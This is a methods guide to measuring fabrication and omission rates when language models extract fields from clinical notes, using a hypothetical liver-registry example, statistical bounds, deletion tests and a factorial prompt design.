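The scoring program that Ferguson and colleagues wrote for ExtractBench treats a field as present if it holds a value, null if the output marks it as empty, and missing if the output doesn't contain it. They count only missing fields as omissions, so their scheme has no name for a null where the reference has a value. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), who built a different benchmark also called ExtractBench, score a missing field as if it were null.

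For a clinical test, it makes sense to record all three states and then count them like this:

| The note | Value | Null or default | Missing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the information | right or wrong | omission | omission and format error |
| is silent | fabricated value | correct default | format error |

The two forms of omission need different fixes. A missing field suggests a problem with the output's structure or length, while a default value suggests that the model missed the evidence or treated it as too weak.

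Outputs that can't be parsed should be counted separately. Otherwise, a prompt that produced broken JSON for every note that lacks the requested information would appear to cause no fabrication. PhantomFill's metrics similarly count refusals as successes.

The team should also decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. Ferguson and colleagues write a rule into the schema for each field, such as an exact match for an identifier, a small tolerance for an amount or the same meaning for free text. In the liver registry, such a rule would determine whether "2.3 cm" is correct when the label is "23 mm".

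### Three rates instead of one

With these labels, three rates describe how a prompt performs on a field:

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{invented values}}{\text{silent notes}}$$

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\text{blanks or defaults on informative notes}}{\text{informative notes}}$$

$$\text{share of returned values that are correct} = \frac{\text{right values}}{\text{all values returned}}$$

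Suppose the registry tests two prompts on 200 liver reports, 60 of which record whether the patient had chemotherapy before surgery. The loose prompt contains only a request for the field, and the strict prompt adds the four rules. All the counts in this example are hypothetical.

| Result | Loose prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| right, on 60 informative reports | 54 | 46 |
| wrong, on 60 informative reports | 3 | 2 |
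| blank or default, on 60 informative reports | 3 | 12 |
| correctly left empty, on 140 silent reports | 112 | 136 |
| invented, on 140 silent reports | 28 | 4 |

The next table adds a program that always returns the default:

| Measure | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Always the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 83% | 91% | 70% |
| fabrication rate | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| omission rate | 5% | 20% | 100% |
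| returned values that are correct | 64% | 88% | none returned |

The strict prompt raises accuracy by eight percentage points, removing 24 invented values but losing eight true ones. That trade-off is probably good for a study of chemotherapy outcomes, but bad for a team that wants to find every treated patient and will check each record by hand anyway.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the notes are informative. If *p* is that share, then

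$$\text{accuracy} = p \times (\text{share right on informative notes}) + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{fabrication rate})$$

Here *p* is 0.30. In a hospital where 90% of reports mention chemotherapy, the same prompts with the same error rates would score 89% (loose) and 79% (strict), reversing their order. The two prompts tie when about 56% of reports are informative. The share of returned values that are correct also depends on the mix, and for the strict prompt it would fall from 88% to about 73% if only 10% of reports were informative. A team that adds informative notes to its sample can use the fabrication and omission rates as they are, but has to recalculate the other two measures for the hospital's real mix.

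F1 also doesn't show the trade-off between invented and missed answers. It is 0.74 for the loose prompt and 0.82 for the strict one. Huang and colleagues plan to flag any variable with an F1 below 0.80. A similar rule would flag the loose prompt but pass the strict one, even though the strict prompt misses a fifth of the documented answers.

The denominator of a published rate is worth checking for the same reason. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, found that a model returned a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. But the 1,063 cases are all the possible combinations of variables and values, not just those where the record lacks the information, so the model could invent values much more often in those cases. Likewise, dividing the loose prompt's 28 inventions by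 all 200 reports, instead of only those that lack the information, would lower its rate from 20% to 14%.

### Rare errors and small differences

Suppose another prompt invents nothing on the 140 silent reports. Its true fabrication rate could still be about 2%. If the rate is *f* and the reports are independent, the chance of seeing no invention in *n* reports is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

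$$(1 - f)^{140} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{140} \approx 2.1\%$$

At a rate of 2%, 10,000 reports that don't mention the item would put 200 false entries in the registry. When a test finds no inventions, dividing 3 by the number of notes gives an approximate upper limit on the rate for any sample of reasonable size. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 notes that don't mention the item, with no inventions. Some interval methods give higher limits. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) reported no wrong answers in a small test on 61 synthetic notes, with a 95% interval that reached 5.9%. With no wrong answers on 140 notes, the same method gives an upper limit of 2.7%.

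Comparing two prompts on the same notes gets more information from a small sample. Taken separately, the omission rates in the example are very uncertain, and their 95% intervals overlap, at about 2% to 14% for the loose prompt and 12% to 32% for the strict one. But suppose the strict prompt missed the same three reports as the loose one, plus nine others. Then the prompts disagree on nine reports, and the strict prompt missed all nine. If the prompts were equally prone to omissions, the probability of all nine disagreements going the same way would be 1 in 256, the same as for nine coin tosses. Even if the two prompts missed entirely different reports, the split would be 12 to 3, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 3.5% under the same assumption. The team can do this calculation only if it saves the output for every note, not just the totals.

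Notes from the same patient are not independent, since the same odd phrase may recur in all of them. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when comparing two ways of extracting bowel symptoms and family history from 578 notes about 326 patients. They repeatedly drew patients at random, kept all of each patient's notes together, and calculated the difference in F1 between the two systems for each draw. The systems' separate F1 intervals overlapped (0.70 to 0.76 and 0.74 to 0.80), but the interval for the difference was 0.020 to 0.051, which excludes zero.

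### Reading the errors

The rates say how often a prompt fails, but choosing a repair means reading the notes behind them. *Dementia-R1* shows how much a good score can cover. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports an expert audit of 600 values that a model had extracted from clinical notes about dementia, of which 589 were correct. The 11 errors had three quite different causes:

- In three cases, the model gave a value although the note contained only the name of the test.
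- In four, it missed a value that lay outside the stretch of text it had received.
- In the other four, it misread an abbreviation, for example by taking "GDS" to mean the Geriatric Depression Scale and not the Global Deterioration Scale.

A default rule might prevent the first group of errors. The second group needs a longer extract and the third needs a better field description, so a stricter prompt would not help with either.

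Some apparent errors aren't the model's. Huang and colleagues sort each discrepancy into ambiguity in the source, a mistake by an annotator, or a mistake in extraction. Only extraction mistakes are a reason to change the prompt. If two doctors disagree about whether "cut surface" means the surgical margin, no wording can make a model reliably right. A team that also records whether each extraction mistake was a fabrication, an omission or a wrong value will know which error rates a revised prompt should change.

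Once the team has revised a prompt to fix these errors, the same notes can no longer test it fairly. Huang and colleagues plan to write their prompt using data from 50 patients, then freeze it before extracting the study data. A smaller project can do the same by setting aside half of its labelled notes until the prompt is final.

### What a quotation check can and cannot catch

Searching the note for each quotation catches invented ones cheaply, but they may be a small part of the problem.

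Hooman and colleagues had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters label seven findings in each note and give evidence for them. A second stage searched the note for the evidence and asked the same model whether that evidence supported the finding. This stage flagged 367 of 4,033 answers, some for more than one reason. Only eight had evidence with no match in the note, 13 had no evidence and 46 had a weak match, while 222 failed the check of clinical meaning. In one case, the model had answered "Yes" to abdominal pain but correctly quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding.

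These flags came from a model and are not confirmed errors. In 226 of the 367 cases, the system kept its original answer on review. Judged against the clinician's labels, the whole process corrected 98 answers and made 35 correct answers wrong. The share of positive answers that were right rose from 76% to 85%, so checking the meaning was worthwhile.

A "No" usually comes without a quotation to check, so Hooman and colleagues searched the note for the symptom's various names. The search flagged 189 answers, but the system caught about the same share of true findings before the second stage (70.5%) as after it (70.2%). Filler text copied from the note can also pass a search of the note.

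The opposite mistake is to reject a true value because its quotation is incomplete. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 answered questions from medical guidelines, and 98.0% of its claims had a word-for-word quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Searching the same guideline sections again for better quotations raised that to 85.1%, so for nearly half of the claims, the source contained the support but the model had quoted too little of it.

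If software replaces a value with the default whenever its supporting quotation fails a check, the check causes omissions, and a test should count them. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, used such a check on published research reviews. They compared 60 reviews with the extracted data by hand and recorded the model's errors separately from the values the check had removed. A hospital can get the same information by scoring the output before and after the check.

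### Deleting the answer

In a deletion test, someone removes the sentence that holds the answer and runs the note again with the same prompt. The team then knows that the note is silent on that item. In the liver report, they could remove "The tumour comes to within 4 mm of the cut surface", and the surgical margin should change from 4 to "Not specified". If the model still returns a number, the number is fabricated.

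The test is particularly useful for negative findings. When someone deletes "No vascular invasion", the answer should change from "No" to "Not specified". A model that still says "No" is treating a missing statement as a negative finding, and its original answer, though correct, may not have depended on the sentence. Deletion can also show what led to an unsupported inference. If the model answers "Yes" for chemotherapy but stops doing so when the sentence about steatosis is deleted, the mention of fatty liver probably prompted the guess.

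Deleting one sentence often isn't enough to remove a fact from a note. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives editing instructions for short questions about social bias that would also suit clinical notes. The editor removes the fact from every sentence that states it, leaves no fragment behind, rewrites any clause that also holds a fact worth keeping, and then rereads the whole text. To delete the tumour's size from the liver report, the editor would cut "23 mm across" but keep "One metastasis of colorectal adenocarcinoma".

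The remaining text can also reveal a withheld fact indirectly. *PSEBench* (2026), which withholds facts from accounts of patient safety incidents, requires that a clinically literate reader be unable to work out the answer from what is left. A registry could check this by asking a doctor who hasn't seen the original note to work out the answer.

A note edited for testing should not show that information was removed. Andrew tested the effect of such a notice on synthetic notes, asking a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment. The model could answer null. When Andrew left 579 notes intact but added a sentence saying that the necessary information had been omitted, the share that the model answered fell from 58.9% to zero. The model was evidently responding to the added sentence. A marker such as "[removed]"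 could therefore make a prompt look much safer than it is.

Andrew also removed the information silently. On 238 notes from which no clue seemed to remain, the share the model answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7%, though it should have answered none of them. The 27.7% may understate how often the model answers when information is missing, because the same model had helped select these notes by failing to find the answer in them. On 269 other notes, where weak hints remained, it answered about as often as before, but its agreement with the original answer fell from 85.1% to 38.4%.

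Andrew checked whether editing alone changed the model's behaviour by having the same editor lightly reword 452 notes and leave the answer in. The share answered barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.1%. A hospital should include a similar control, for example by deleting an unrelated sentence from each note.

The fabrication rate on notes with information edited out belongs in a separate column from the rate on notes that never included it. Doctors leave things out for reasons, and a report whose mention of chemotherapy was deleted may still contain more hints of it than one that never mentioned it.

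### Eight prompts that separate the rules

The loose and strict prompts in the 200-report example differ in several ways at once, so the result can't show which rule removed the inventions or caused the omissions. Switching three features on and off independently gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts:

| Prompt | Default rule | Escape value | Commentary ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off |
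| 3 | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | off |
| 5 | off | off | on |
| 6 | on | off | on |
| 7 | off | on | on |
| 8 | on | on | on |

The escape value for the chemotherapy field is "Not specified". Without it, the only permitted answers are "Yes" and "No". The default rule tells the model to use the field's default if the report doesn't mention chemotherapy. That default is "Not specified" if the list of permitted answers includes it, and "No" otherwise. With the rule off, the prompt has no instruction about missing information. Turning off the commentary ban means deleting the sentence that forbids explanations, without adding a request for reasoning. Everything else stays the same, including any hidden reasoning by the model. A mask over the whole output would prevent commentary in all eight prompts, so none should be used.

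The scoring needs two adjustments. First, the team should count invented "Yes" and "No" answers separately. When a report doesn't mention chemotherapy, "No" counts as a fabricated value even if the prompt prescribed it, and prompts 2 and 6 will produce many such answers by design. Second, when a report does record chemotherapy, the team should count every missed "Yes" as an omission, whether the model returned "No" or "Not specified". Otherwise, the prompts without an escape value would seem to cause no omissions, because they don't let the model return a blank.

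| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| 1 with 3, and 5 with 7 | whether the model uses "Not specified" merely because the list offers it |
| 3 with 4, and 7 with 8 | what the default rule adds once the escape value is there |
| 1 with 2, and 5 with 6 | how far a default of "No" replaces invented "Yes" answers, and how many true ones it costs |
| 2 with 4, and 6 with 8 | what changes when the prescribed default is "Not specified" and not "No" |
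| 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7, and 4 with 8 | what the commentary ban does |

Usman did not test an escape value together with an instruction to use it, so comparing prompts 7 and 8 would fill that gap. The commentary ban may matter most when there is no escape value, because the model can then indicate only in an explanation that the report doesn't give the information. If so, the results will differ more between prompts 1 and 5 than between prompts 3 and 7. To check this, the team has to read the explanations as well as the JSON.

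Running eight prompts on 200 reports takes 1,600 runs and no extra labels. A team that can manage only half as many runs could use prompts 4, 6, 7 and 8. Prompt 8 is the full strict prompt, and the other three each leave out one of its features. This smaller design can't show how the features interact. In either design, a feature has to change the results for at least six reports, all in the same direction, for its effect to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 140 silent reports, six such changes would shift the fabrication rate by about four percentage points.

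### When to run the test again

The results apply only to the model, schema and prompt tested. Murin found that changing the model altered the answers more than changing the prompt did, so a registry that switches models should repeat the test on its labelled notes before it adds new records to old ones. If it adds a field, it also has to label the notes for that field, and a new option in a closed list may make some old labels wrong.

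The same model can give different answers when nothing in the setup has changed. Andrew ran one model twice on 1,000 notes with random sampling turned off, and it gave answers for 700 notes the first time and 694 the second. A difference of six notes between two prompts could therefore be noise, and running each prompt twice shows how much noise there is. Huang and colleagues plan to repeat their extraction with the same model and to run it once with another. If agreement between the two runs of the same model falls below a kappa of 0.90 for any variable, they will look for ambiguity in the prompt. They will also record the model's version, its settings and the exact prompt. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether a rise in recorded chemotherapy came from a change in the patients or from a software update.
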